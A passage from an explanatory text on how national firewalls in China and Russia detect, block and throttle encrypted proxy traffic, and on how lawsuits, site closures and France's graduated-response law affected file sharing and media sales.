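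A rise in bridge use is especially easy to misread as a sign that a block has failed, because a successful block on direct connections can cause it. Suppose 100,000 people in a country connect to Tor directly and 1,000 use bridges. If the government blocks every direct connection and 9,000 of the people affected switch to bridges, bridge use rises tenfold even though the country has lost about 90% of its Tor users.

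## How does a national firewall recognise encrypted and high-volume traffic?

Making traffic look random, as obfs4 does for Tor, worked well in China as long as the censors were unwilling to block everything they couldn't identify. On 6 November 2021, Chinese users began to report that their proxies, servers abroad that forward traffic to blocked sites, had stopped working. Many of these proxies ran Shadowsocks or VMess, two popular programs that, like obfs4, encrypt every byte from the first packet on. This fully encrypted traffic has no readable header for a filter to detect. An ordinary secure web connection, by contrast, uses a protocol called TLS and opens with a partly readable message about the versions and options the browser supports.

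China's national filtering system, the Great Firewall, relies on deep packet inspection, which examines the contents and form of traffic as well as its addresses. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, by Wu, Sippe and colleagues, found that a new filter let through whatever resembled ordinary traffic and blocked much of the rest, without any description of the traffic it was meant to stop.

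### Blocking whatever looks random

The researchers rented servers in Beijing and San Francisco. A program in Beijing connected to an American server, sent a chosen string of bytes and closed the connection, while the team recorded the traffic at both ends. If the string triggered the firewall, further connections from the same computer to the same port of that server failed for up to three minutes, so the team treated five failures in a row as a block. Because the firewall acted on only about a quarter of the connections that matched its rules, they sent each string up to 25 times before concluding that it did not trigger blocking.

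They began with each of the 256 possible bytes, repeated 100 times. Forty of them triggered a block, and all forty consisted of four ones and four zeros in binary. There are 70 such bytes, but the other 30 stand for printable characters (unaccented letters, digits, punctuation and the space). From many experiments like this, Wu and colleagues inferred five exemptions. The firewall let a connection through if its first data packet met any of them:

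1. The bytes contained on average no more than 3.4 ones, or at least 4.6.
2. The first six bytes were all printable.
3. More than half of the bytes were printable.
4. More than 20 printable bytes came in a row.
5. The opening bytes matched TLS or HTTP, the two main web protocols.

The first rule is a crude test of randomness. Each bit of random data is equally likely to be one or zero, so a byte contains four ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(8 × ¼) ≈ 1.41. For the average over a packet of n bytes, the standard deviation is

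1.41 ÷ √n,

which comes to 0.1 for 200 bytes. About 95% of random packets of that length average between 3.8 and 4.2, and the exemption limits are six standard deviations from the middle, so practically none escape. With 50 bytes the standard deviation is 0.2, and about 0.3% do.

Most ordinary traffic is well outside this band. The message Google Chrome sends to open a TLS connection averages 1.56 ones per byte, because it contains long runs of zeros. English prose is closer, at roughly 3.6, because lower-case letters contain three to six ones and a space contains only one. A narrower band around four would exclude most long passages of text, but the firewall's band is wide enough to catch short random packets, so it also includes prose. This may be why the firewall needs the rules about printable characters. Those rules don't cover Chinese characters, which the firewall blocked in both encodings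 the researchers tried.

Rules this simple were easy to get around. The firewall looked only at the first data packet, so sending a single exclamation mark one second before 200 random bytes got a connection through. Wu and colleagues suggested to developers on 13 January 2022 that proxy software make its first six bytes printable, and three programs did so by the next day. A later version adds ones or zeros to a packet until its average leaves the band, then shuffles the bits. This lengthens the packet by at most about 18%.

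A censor could have defeated the first trick by ignoring the first few bytes, but the trick reportedly still worked in February 2023. Similar changes helped in Iran, where one service went from completely blocked to 850,000 daily users. In a later talk on the study, Wu said this kind of blocking ended in China on 15 March 2023. The reason is not public, but so many proxies had adopted the workarounds by then that the filter may no longer have caught enough to be worth running.

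### Connecting to the suspect

A censor can also test a suspected proxy server by connecting to it and seeing how it responds, which is called active probing. If the server behaves like a proxy, the censor blocks its address.

China's firewall has sent such probes since at least 2011. In 2012 it used them against Tor, whose software then offered an unusual list of encryption methods when it opened a connection. The firewall watched for that list and then probed the server to confirm that it belonged to Tor. From May 2019 it also probed suspected Shadowsocks servers, which it identified by the length and randomness of the first packet in a connection.

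Developers responded by making Shadowsocks servers, like obfs4 bridges, reveal nothing to anyone without the right secret. Servers with the new defences ran in China from September 2020 until the blocking of November 2021. Wu and colleagues believe the defences' success is partly why China began to block traffic on its appearance alone.

The firewall still probes servers, but rarely. In tests in 2022, about 33,000 connections that each carried 200 random bytes triggered 141 probes, while packets of 2 or 50 bytes triggered none. In more than 99% of cases, the firewall blocked the connection without probing the server first. Blocking traffic by its appearance takes effect immediately and needs no cooperation from the server, but it lacks the confirmation that made active probing accurate.

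### What a small error rate costs

To estimate how much traffic the five rules would block by mistake, Wu and colleagues applied them to 1.7 billion connections on the University of Colorado Boulder's network, without blocking anything. The rules flagged 9.7 million connections, or 0.6%. Most of these were probably false alarms, because few people at an American university need to evade censorship, and many of the flagged connections began with the same few bytes, which random data would almost never do. The mix of traffic leaving China is different, so the error rate there could be higher or lower.

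An error rate of 0.6% sounds small, but the filter meets far more innocent connections than proxy connections. If p is the proportion of connections that go to proxies, d the proportion of those that the filter detects, and f its false-positive rate, then the proportion of flagged connections that really are proxies is

p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose a billion connections leave a country each day and one in a thousand goes to a proxy. If the filter flags all million proxy connections and about six million others, about six in seven of its flags are wrong. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

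The censor can improve these odds by looking only where proxies are likely to be. Suppose 2% of connections go to companies that rent out servers, and that 2% includes 90% of the proxy connections.

| | Filter everything | Filter server-rental companies only |
|---|---|---|
| Connections examined | 1,000 million | 20 million |
| Proxy connections flagged | 1 million | 0.9 million |
| Innocent connections flagged | 6 million | 0.11 million |
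| Flagged connections that are proxies | 14% | 89% |

China's firewall applied the filter to only a small share of addresses. Researchers tested a tenth of the internet's addresses and got clear results for 5.5 million, of which 98% were unaffected. The affected addresses were mostly at companies that rent servers to anyone, such as DigitalOcean and Linode. The firewall did not apply the filter to large content delivery networks such as Akamai and Cloudflare.

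The firewall also blocked only 26.3% of the connections that matched its rules. This reduces the number of innocent connections lost. At first it spares the same proportion of proxy connections, but proxy users keep connecting to the same server. The chance that ten connections in a row all get through is 0.737^10, or about 5%, and one block stops all TCP connections (the usual kind) from that user to that port for two or three minutes. Someone who connects to an innocent server once has a 74% chance of getting through, even if the traffic looks random.

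The base-rate problem will not deter a government that is willing to accept the damage. Even the crude filter in the first column, which is wrong about six of every seven connections it blocks, blocks only six innocent connections in a thousand. Someone who opens 500 connections a day would lose three, and most people would just reload the page. A bank whose payment traffic looked random would suffer more, but the government could exempt it.

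Russia accepted a far higher error rate in early 2022, when it blocked all international connections that used QUIC, a newer web protocol. Heitmann, Niere and colleagues (2026), in *On Russia's Early Introduction of QUIC SNI Censorship*, date the start to about 26 February, two days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. QUIC traffic from Russia to Cloudflare fell by 46% at that time, relative to older web protocols. They think the block ended on 3 June. Nearly all the blocked connections were legitimate, but browsers can usually fall back on TLS when QUIC fails, so the block probably did the public little harm.

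### Filters inside internet providers

Russia's filtering depends on boxes called TSPUs, which the state had internet providers install in their networks. A TSPU is in-path, meaning traffic has to pass through it, so it can discard packets before they go further. China's firewall mostly works on-path, inspecting a copy of the traffic while the original travels on, so it can only interfere afterwards.

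Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (2022) found in *TSPU* that 70% of the boxes were at most two hops (steps between routers) from the address at the end of the line. The system had taken three years to go from idea to deployment. They describe it as "Decentralized deployment, centralized control", which makes it, like the Tor network, dispersed but not decentralised.

After June 2022 the boxes became more selective about QUIC. The first packet of a QUIC connection contains the name of the site, encrypted with keys that anyone can work out from public information. The TSPU decrypts the packet, reads the name and drops the packet if the name is on a blocklist. In March and April 2026, Heitmann and colleagues sent test packets from three Russian cities to a server in Germany. They also tested 100,000 popular domains, and the boxes blocked the same 2,644 over both TLS and QUIC. A blocked connection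 stayed blocked for seven minutes, and each new attempt restarted the seven minutes.

The boxes did not block the second version of QUIC, so using it is an easy way to get past them for now. This may soon change if people start to use it. The Anti-Corruption Foundation (ACF), a Russian opposition group, argues that Russian censors typically find and attack a method of circumvention once it becomes uniform, visible and widely used.

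China began reading the server names in QUIC packets in April 2024, later than Russia did. *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* reports that decrypting so many packets strains the firewall, so it misses more connections even under moderate traffic. Computing capacity therefore limits a national filter, as collateral damage does, although a government can buy more machines.

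Other governments can buy the whole system from Geedge Networks, whose chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is called the father of the Great Firewall by Chinese internet users. On 11 September 2025, activists published more than 500 gigabytes of files from Geedge and the MESA Lab, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*, the files show that Geedge serves several Chinese provinces and has exported its technology to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and at least one other country.

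Its main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* describes it as a device that telecom operators can install to scan, filter or block almost all of a country's internet traffic. Tom's Hardware's *China's Great Firewall springs huge leak* reports that the leaked code refers to modules that recognise and slow particular circumvention tools.

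A team of academics then rebuilt the gateway from its source code and ran a copy, as *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* describes. They looked for quirks, such as how the software generates random numbers, that would identify the same code elsewhere. Cimpanu (2026), in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*, reports that they found a match in China, but only in one of the firewall's three known DNS injectors, which send false answers when a computer looks up a website's address. The other two may come from different suppliers.

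The researchers also found the code poorly written and full of parts copied from elsewhere. In one case, an update to the database that recognises applications made a core program restart. The researchers expect developers of circumvention tools to exploit such faults. Geedge's code is now public, so these developers can read it, just as censors have always been able to read theirs.

### What traffic gives away when its content is hidden

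An internet provider that cannot read the contents of a connection can still see how much data moves in each direction, when, and for how long. Someone reading web pages downloads a few megabytes in a burst and then pauses. A BitTorrent user may upload for hours to dozens of addresses, many of them home connections. A mining machine moves very little data, but it exchanges short messages with its pool day and night, more regularly than most people use the internet.

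The volume of traffic is harder to disguise than its form. A computer that uploads at 10 megabits per second all day sends 108 gigabytes. Encryption doesn't reduce that total, and padding, or dummy data that hides a pattern, increases it. The user could divide the flow among many connections, but the provider can add them up with a simple counter for each customer. This matters much more to a network that moves a lot of data, as AI training does, than to someone who reads banned news. Cloud backups and security cameras also produce large uploads, so a censor who relied on volume alone would face the base-rate problem again.

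A firewall can recognise proxy traffic by the TLS handshakes inside it. When someone visits a secure website through a proxy, the connection to the proxy contains a second connection to the site, which begins with its own handshake. The browser sends a short message, receives a longer one and sends another short one. Encryption hides the contents of these messages but not their approximate sizes, order or timing. *Fingerprinting Obfuscated Proxy Traffic with Encapsulated TLS Handshakes* describes a filter that looks for this pattern and was tested inside an internet provider with more than a million users. Such a filter doesn't depend on flaws in any one proxy program, because all of them carry one connection inside another.

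*Server, Client, or Relay?* (2026) proposes detecting a proxy by the connections it opens after a user connects to it. If a user in China visits a Chinese website through a proxy in Germany, the German server receives a connection from China and opens another one back into China. Few ordinary web servers do both. The method first narrows the search to foreign companies that rent out servers, as the Great Firewall did in 2021. It misses any proxy whose outgoing traffic never goes back into China, so it is unlikely to detect one used only to visit foreign sites.

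Researchers designed both methods, and a technique that works in a trial may take too many resources to run across a whole country. Vilalonga, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) note in *Obscura* that censors have tended to prefer tools that need few resources, such as lists of proxy addresses, active probing and packet inspection, over complex statistical analysis. The five rules of 2021 fit this pattern, since each needs only a little counting or matching on one packet. Together they disrupted several of the most popular proxy programs in China until the developers changed the programs.

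### Slowing traffic instead of blocking it

Filters that target high-volume traffic are older, and some of the best-known belonged to a company, the American cable provider Comcast. In 2007 Comcast was interfering with customers who uploaded files through BitTorrent. Its equipment forged reset packets, the messages one computer sends another to end a connection. Each computer received a reset that seemed to come from the other, so both closed the connection.

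Comcast at first denied blocking anything. That October the Associated Press tried to share a copy of the King James Bible over BitTorrent and ran into the interference. The Electronic Frontier Foundation recorded the traffic at both ends of a transfer and found resets that neither computer had sent. Wu and colleagues later used much the same method on the Great Firewall. Comcast said it was only managing congestion. But the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems had volunteers run simulated BitTorrent transfers from home and found interference at all hours, including times when the network should have been quiet.

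In August 2008 the Federal Communications Commission ordered Comcast to stop interfering with BitTorrent traffic. A court overturned the order in 2010 because the commission had exceeded its authority, but by then Comcast had switched to slowing its heaviest users at busy times, whatever program they used. Encryption might have hidden BitTorrent from the old system, but it could not help against the new one, which selected users by their traffic volume.

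Governments also throttle traffic, or slow it down. In July 2024 Russia began to throttle YouTube, first over TLS and a week later also over QUIC. The boxes recognised YouTube by the site name in the opening packet. According to Heitmann and colleagues, speeds differed from place to place, and on 8 August Russia blocked the site completely over TLS. Throttling can make video unwatchable while the government denies blocking anything, and users may blame YouTube or their provider. To demonstrate throttling, a tester has to compare two similar transfers on the same route at the same time, with only one carrying the name that triggers the filter.

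An even simpler approach is to limit volume without recognising the traffic. Russia's 16-kilobyte limit on downloads from some foreign services lets a short text message through but stops almost every modern web page.

In China it is harder to tell whether slow traffic is deliberate. In a study published in 2020, Pengxiong Zhu and colleagues measured connections between China and other countries and described what they named the Great Bottleneck of China. Many connections into the mainland became very slow for hours every day, while traffic in the other direction was much faster. Deliberate throttling could cause this, but so could a shortage of capacity on busy links, which a government could leave unfixed to discourage the use of foreign services. Disguising traffic would not help against congestion, because a congested link delays everything that passes through it.

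## Did lawsuits against operators and users end file sharing?

Throttling slows file sharing but doesn't close the services that organise it. From 1999, music and film companies sued these services one after another to close them, mostly in the United States. Governments later brought criminal cases too. The companies and prosecutors won nearly every major case against an operator, yet people still share files with BitTorrent.

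### From Napster to LimeWire

Napster, launched in 1999, was the first file-sharing program with tens of millions of users. Songs travelled directly between users' computers, but Napster's central servers held the index. The program sent them a list of each user's songs at login, and they handled every search.

Napster lost its case because of its index. In February 2001 a federal appeals court found the company probably liable for its users' copyright infringement, because it knew about the infringement, helped with it, profited from it and could have stopped it by removing songs from the index. Napster then had to block every song the record companies listed. It said its filter caught more than 99% of them, but the trial judge insisted that it block them all, and the service went offline that July.

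Napster's successors got rid of the central index. Grokster and Kazaa used a network called FastTrack, in which users' computers with fast connections listed the files on nearby machines and answered searches. Grokster only handed out the software and sold advertising, and two lower courts ruled in its favour because it had no control over what people traded.

In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against Grokster on another ground. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the justices relied on the "active steps" the company had taken to encourage infringement, such as marketing its program to Napster's users. Under this inducement test, Grokster's inability to control the network no longer protected it. Removing the index had worked as a legal defence for about four years before the ruling. Grokster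 closed in November 2005.

LimeWire was a program for Gnutella, a network that no company owned and anyone could write software for. In May 2010 a federal judge found that LimeWire's maker had induced infringement, and in October she ordered it to disable searching, downloading and uploading in the program. In surveys by the research firm NPD of Americans who downloaded music from such networks, the share using LimeWire fell from 56% in the third quarter to 32% in the fourth, while the share using FrostWire, a close copy based on LimeWire's published source code, rose from 10% to 21%. NPD also estimated that the share of all American internet users who downloaded music this way fell from 16% at the end of 2007 to 9% at the end of 2010.

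### Websites, servers and arrests

The first version of BitTorrent, which was not designed to avoid lawsuits, brought back central servers in the form of trackers and websites with torrent files. The Pirate Bay, founded in Sweden in 2003, ran both. Swedish police seized its servers in May 2006, but the site was back within three days. In April 2009 a Stockholm court convicted four men of assisting copyright infringement, sentenced each to a year in prison and ordered them to pay 30 million kronor in damages. An appeals court later shortened three of the sentences and raised the damages, but the site stayed online.

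The Pirate Bay also removed components it didn't need. It switched off its tracker in November 2009, because users could now find each other through BitTorrent's distributed hash table. In 2012 it replaced most torrent files with magnet links, which contain little more than a torrent's identifier. The user's software gets the rest of the torrent file from other users. Someone then compressed the links to all of the site's roughly 1.6 million torrents into a 90-megabyte file, small enough for anyone to keep a copy. But the site still needed a server to provide a search page with new releases, and another police raid in December 2014 took it offline for nearly two months.

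Megaupload was much more centralised than any of these networks. It was a cyberlocker, a company that stored files on its own servers and let users share links to them. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, report that it held 25 petabytes (25 million gigabytes) and was at one point the thirteenth most visited site on the internet. Some film piracy had moved from BitTorrent to cyberlockers, so it is only partly true that each generation of file sharing had fewer central components than the last. Many users seem to have preferred cyberlockers for their convenience, even though prosecutors could close them and couldn't close BitTorrent.

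In January 2012 US prosecutors charged Megaupload's operators with criminal copyright infringement and other offences, and seized the servers. Within days none of the site's files were available. Police in New Zealand arrested the founder, Kim Dotcom, and several colleagues. In 2023 a court there sentenced two of them to about two and a half years in prison.

KickassTorrents, which had overtaken The Pirate Bay as the most popular torrent site, closed in July 2016. The site offered only an index, but US prosecutors charged its alleged owner, a Ukrainian named Artem Vaulin, with conspiracy to commit criminal copyright infringement and money laundering. Polish police arrested him, and the United States seized the site's domain names. Investigators had linked him to the site partly through an internet address used both for an iTunes purchase and to log in to the site's Facebook page. Copies of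 the site appeared within days, and users could also go back to The Pirate Bay.

### Lawsuits against users

In September 2003, American record companies began suing individual file sharers. Their investigators collected the addresses of computers that offered songs, and the companies used the courts to make internet providers reveal the customers' names. Over the next five years they sued or threatened about 35,000 people, most of whom settled for a few thousand dollars. A few fought the claims and fared much worse. Jammie Thomas-Rasset of Minnesota ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs.

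For most users the risk was still tiny. Suppose 20 million Americans were sharing files. With 7,000 cases a year, each had a 0.035% chance of being a target, and at $4,000 per settlement the expected cost was

0.00035 × $4,000 = $1.40 a year.

The companies picked people who offered many songs, so heavy sharers faced a greater risk than this average.

*Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues, 2006) tracked more than 2,000 file sharers while record companies announced and filed their first lawsuits against users. Sharing declined overall, though people who had offered many songs reacted differently from those who had offered few. Plenty of music remained available, because a few copies of a popular song are enough to supply everyone on a network who wants it.

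Other evidence on these suits conflicts. In telephone surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in the spring of 2003 to 14% at the end of the year. But *Is P2P dying or just hiding?* (Karagiannis, Broido and colleagues, 2004) measured traffic on major internet links and found no decline in file sharing. Probably some people had stopped and others had become less willing to admit to it on the phone. Traffic also depends on file size, so a few people downloading films could replace the traffic of many who had stopped downloading songs.

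The companies announced in December 2008 that they would stop filing new suits of this kind.

### Sweden's 2009 law

Sweden offers a better test because a law there increased the risk for every file sharer on a known date. From 1 April 2009, copyright owners could learn from internet providers who was using a suspicious IP address. Nordstrom (2009), in *Sweden*, reported that daily traffic had dropped by more than 40% after the law took effect, according to Netnod, an exchange where Swedish internet providers pass traffic to one another.

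The longer-term effect was smaller. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compares Sweden with Norway and Finland, which did not introduce the law then. It estimates that the law reduced internet traffic by 16% and increased music sales by 36% during the first six months. The traffic figure covers all online activity, so file sharing must have fallen by a larger percentage. If it made up half of all traffic, for instance, it fell by about a third. Encryption and VPNs are unlikely to explain the drop, since they do not reduce traffic.

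After six months the effects had almost disappeared. TorrentFreak (2014), a news site about file sharing, reports that traffic and sales of physical music returned to normal and only the increase in digital sales remained. Adermon and Liang think the threat lost its effect because prosecutions were few and slow. Only a handful of file sharers went to court in the first few years, while hundreds of thousands took steps to avoid detection.

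The size of the effect on sales is less certain than its direction. The sales figures were quarterly, according to Copyright Evidence's *Adermon and Liang (2011)*, a catalogue entry on an earlier version of the study, so the estimate for the first six months depends on two quarters in three countries. The Pirate Bay verdict came 16 days after the law took effect, so it can't explain the fall in traffic on 1 April, but it may also have helped keep people away from file sharing that spring.

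The researchers' estimates changed somewhat between versions. *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010) put the fall in traffic at 18% and found no significant effect on cinema ticket or DVD sales. Music companies therefore had a better case than film companies that piracy was replacing their sales.

### What the film studios gained from closing Megaupload

Because Megaupload closed everywhere at once, Danaher and Smith estimated the effect of its closure by comparing countries where it had been more popular with countries where it had been less popular. If the closure led people to buy from legal shops, sales should have risen most where Megaupload had been most popular.

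Three major film studios gave them weekly figures for digital sales and rentals in 12 countries from September 2011 to May 2012. The researchers allowed for seasonal changes common to all the countries and for each country's own trend. Their model implies that sales rose by

e^(β × m) − 1,

where m is the share of a country's internet users who visited Megaupload or its streaming site in December 2011, and β is between about 2.5 and 3.2. The table applies this to four of the countries.

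| Country | Visited Megaupload | Digital films sold per week before the closure | Implied rise in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 16.9% | 2,372 | 52–73% |
| France | 11.1% | 7,599 | 32–43% |
| Germany | 2.6% | 17,153 | 7–9% |
| United States | 1.8% | 166,348 | 5–6% |

Danaher and Smith estimate that digital revenue across all 12 countries was 6.5–8.5% higher in the 18 weeks after Megaupload's shutdown than it would have been otherwise. That was an extra 14,800 to 19,000 sales and 38,700 to 47,400 rentals a week. The largest percentage gains were in small markets. Megaupload and its sister site had about 24 million visitors a month in the 12 countries, so the studios gained roughly one sale or rental a month for every 80 to 100 visitors. Other studios may have gained too, but most visitors evidently did not become regular customers.

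The study covers only 12 countries, so the result could be a coincidence. Most of the pattern in sales comes from France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico, where digital sales also rose less than elsewhere at Christmas. The researchers still found an effect when they excluded the Christmas season from one calculation. They also repeated the analysis for the following year, when nothing had closed, and found no similar rise in late January. These checks make a seasonal explanation unlikely, but something else could have affected sales in those four countries in early 2012.

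Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017) found a less favourable result for cinemas in *Piracy and box office movie revenues*. They compared films that had been available on Megaupload with films that had not. An earlier version of the paper used weekly takings from many countries in 2011 and 2012, according to Copyright Evidence's entry *Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2015)*. The average effect of Megaupload's closure was negative, and only films that opened in a relatively large number of cinemas benefited. They suggest that people who watch a pirated film tell others about it, which helps a little-known film more than one with a large advertising budget.

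The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Danaher and Smith had data only from major studios, which release many of the films that gained in the study by Peukert and colleagues. The average effect across films can also be negative when total revenue rises, because an obscure film counts as much as a blockbuster. People who can no longer watch a film free at home may also rent it online instead of going to the cinema.

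### Do closed sites simply come back?

Critics of these closures often compare them to whack-a-mole, arguing that a new site appears whenever one closes. Danaher told TorrentFreak (2013) that he and Smith wanted to test this argument. They found that film sales rose after Megaupload closed, which is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that every user moves straight to another free site.

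The argument is right about the protocol. No court has shut down BitTorrent or its distributed hash table, and it is hard to see whom anyone could sue to do so. The files also survive, because they are stored on users' own computers.

The argument is much less convincing about the sites. A copy of KickassTorrents could display the old links, but it lacked the moderators who removed fake files and the uploaders whom users trusted. The original site's owner had been arrested, which must have discouraged some people from starting a replacement. The operators of large sites are also easy to trace through their advertising income, hosting bills and domain names. A site can avoid some of this exposure by staying small and earning nothing, but then fewer people will find it.

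Software can also remove the need for a website. Tribler, a BitTorrent program from Delft University of Technology, lets users search one another's collections directly. It has never been nearly as popular as the big torrent sites, probably because searching a well-kept website is easier and more reliable.

Nobody has shown that closing a single service reduces file sharing for long. Danaher and Smith saw no sign of the effect fading, but their data stop after 18 weeks. The effect in Sweden also lasted that long before it faded. Studies of one closure also miss any cumulative effect. As Danaher and Smith acknowledge, users may look for a new site after one closure but give up after the third.

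### Internet providers after Cox v. Sony

Record companies could not shut down the protocol, and the sites could be replaced, so the companies turned to internet providers. In 2018 they sued Cox, a large American provider, for keeping customers online after repeated complaints that those customers were downloading music through BitTorrent and similar networks. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion.

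American law already gave providers a reason to disconnect such customers. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives a provider a safe harbour, or protection from liability for its customers' infringement, if it has a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Cox had lost that protection because courts found its policy inadequate.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. The Court held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. The Congressional Research Service explains that a copyright owner can show this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement and doing nothing is not enough. The Court also said that the safe harbour is only a defence and does not create a duty to disconnect anyone.

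The Cox ruling immediately affected other cases. In April, record companies gave up claims for $2.6 billion against Verizon and $1.6 billion against Optimum (Broadband Breakfast, *Labels Drop Copyright Suits Against Verizon, Optimum After Cox Ruling*, 2026). The Supreme Court also threw out a judgment against Grande, a Texas provider that a jury had ordered to pay $46.8 million. According to Music Business Worldwide's *After Cox ruling, record labels offer to walk away from Grande piracy*, the companies decided not to pursue the merits of that case either, and the head of the US Copyright Office called the Cox ruling "cataclysmic". By September, another provider, RCN, was asking a court to dismiss what it described as the last major-label case of this kind (Van der Sar, *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*).

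Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox was not liable but warned that providers would now have little reason to act against infringing customers. Lower courts disagree about how far the ruling extends to other businesses. In November 2026 a federal judge in California let a copyright claim against the online shop Shein continue because Shein had allegedly given its suppliers data and instructions that encouraged copying (Baker Botts' *A Crack In The Door That Cox Communications Slammed Shut* (2026)).

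Cox protects general-purpose services much more than specialised ones. An internet provider has a strong defence because it carries pirated films along with all its other traffic. A site like KickassTorrents, which exists mainly to help people find pirated films, could fail either test. Private companies have therefore lost most of their power to make American providers police their customers, but they can still sue the operators of file-sharing services.

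The ruling limits governments far less. It interprets a statute, which Congress could amend to require providers to disconnect infringing customers. It also has no force abroad, where many courts order internet providers to block piracy sites even though the providers have done nothing wrong.

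## Did warning letters and site blocking reduce file sharing?

Governments can use internet providers against file sharing without holding them liable for it. Providers can identify the customer behind an internet address so that an agency can send a warning, or they can block the websites where people find files. France has tried both since 2009.

### France's three strikes

The French law of 2009, usually called Hadopi after the agency that first ran it, introduced a "graduated response", in which a series of warnings is followed by a penalty. Investigators working for copyright owners collect IP addresses from BitTorrent swarms and send them to the agency, which gets the customers' names from the internet providers.

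*Protecting copyright from piracy*, published by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, describes the three stages of the French warning system. A first report of file sharing leads to a warning. A second report within six months leads to another warning, with proof of delivery. If the agency detects more sharing in the following year, it can refer the case to a prosecutor. The subscriber can then be charged with gross negligence for failing to secure the connection, so nobody has to prove who was using the computer. The maximum fine for an individual is €1,500. Judges could at first also suspend a subscriber's internet access for up to a month, but the government withdrew that penalty in 2013.

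Very few people received a third warning in the early years. *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) counts 2.4 million first warnings, 250,000 second warnings and fewer than 1,000 third warnings from October 2010 to about the end of 2013. By then, 54 cases had led to legal action, about one for every 44,000 first warnings.

Prosecutions later became more common. The regulator Arcom replaced Hadopi in 2022, and its report *Les enjeux et les différents instruments de lutte contre le piratage* (2025) says prosecutors handle about 1,400 of these cases a year. Arcom learned of 999 outcomes in 2024, and nearly half were financial penalties. The scheme cost Arcom about €1.3 million that year, including more than €400,000 to compensate internet providers for identifying customers.

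The third stage now faces legal problems. On 30 April 2026 the Conseil d'État ruled that the decree behind the scheme breaches European law. The decree lets Arcom link a person's identity a third time to the works they shared, without first getting permission from a court or independent body. It also fails to ensure that providers keep identifying data separate from other records. The court ordered the government to revise the decree. La Quadrature du Net's *Hadopi (2009–2026)* (2026), a statement by one of the digital rights groups that brought the case, describes this as an order to repeal the decree's core provisions. Arcom may still send the first two warnings, but for minor offences it must first establish that the provider has stored the data properly.

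### Music sales rose before the first warning

Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, tested whether France's Hadopi law affected music sales on Apple's iTunes store. The four major record labels gave them weekly iTunes sales from July 2008 to May 2011 for France, Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. French sales had followed the average of the other five countries until March 2009, when the bill reached the National Assembly and Google searches for "Hadopi" jumped. After that, French sales were consistently higher than predicted from the other countries' sales.

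They estimated the gap by difference-in-differences, the method Ju and colleagues used to compare Bitcoin with Ethereum. After 30 March 2009, the logarithm of French single-song sales rose by 0.203 more than in the other countries, so sales were 22.5% higher (e^0.203 − 1) than they would otherwise have been. Allowing each country its own trend raised the estimate to about 25%, and the results for album sales were similar.

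Chance is hard to rule out because only one country passed the law. The researchers repeated the calculation five times, each time treating one of the other countries as if it had passed the law, and found that the French result was statistically significant at the usual level, although five comparisons are not many.

They also checked whether sales rose most for the music that people pirated most. The estimated increases were 30% for rap and hip hop, 17% for rock and pop, and 7% for classical, Christian, folk and jazz. This order is what we would expect if pirates had become customers, but the differences are not statistically significant, and even the 30% estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

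The extra sales were worth an estimated €13.8 million a year, if independent labels gained as much as the major ones. IFPI, the record industry's international body, paid Danaher for his time presenting the results to it and writing a non-technical version for its internal use. The paper discloses the payment and says the research was independent.

Le Monde suggested that iTunes sales had risen in France simply because people there had bought more iPhones. Danaher, Smith and Telang replied that this would matter only if iPhone ownership had grown faster in France than elsewhere, and sales data showed that it had not. Spain had the largest increase in Apple devices but no unusual rise in iTunes sales.

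The timing makes it harder to attribute the increase in sales to penalties. Parliament passed the law in May 2009, it took effect in October, and the first warnings went out in September 2010, about eighteen months after sales began to rise. Nobody had received a penalty by the end of the study. If the law caused the increase, it did so through publicity and the fear of future punishment.

### How sales could rise without less piracy

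iTunes could have sold more music in France even if nobody had stopped sharing files. The political debate kept online music in the news for months and may have brought legal shops to the attention of people who had never pirated anything. Some may have switched from CDs to downloads without spending more on music. About 80% of French music sales were still physical in 2011, and the study does not cover them. Others may have bought a few songs and continued to download the rest.

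Danaher and colleagues consider these explanations unlikely but cannot rule them out. The agency began promoting legal shops only in mid-2010, long after the increase. People who move from CDs to downloads also tend to buy single songs, yet album sales rose as much as song sales did. Danaher and colleagues also cite an IFPI report that use of file-sharing networks in France fell by 26% after the law, but this evidence is less persuasive because IFPI represents the record industry, which has an interest in the result.

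Arnold and colleagues surveyed 2,000 French internet users in May 2012 and found that 22% used peer-to-peer networks such as BitTorrent, which Hadopi monitored, and 30% used illegal sources that it didn't monitor, such as direct download sites. On average, respondents put the chance of getting caught at 36%.

Their theory is that a first warning with no penalty doesn't deter people from starting to share files. Someone who has never received a warning can share until one arrives and then stop without being penalized. A higher risk of detection gives that person a reason to share less, to postpone the warning, but not to avoid sharing altogether.

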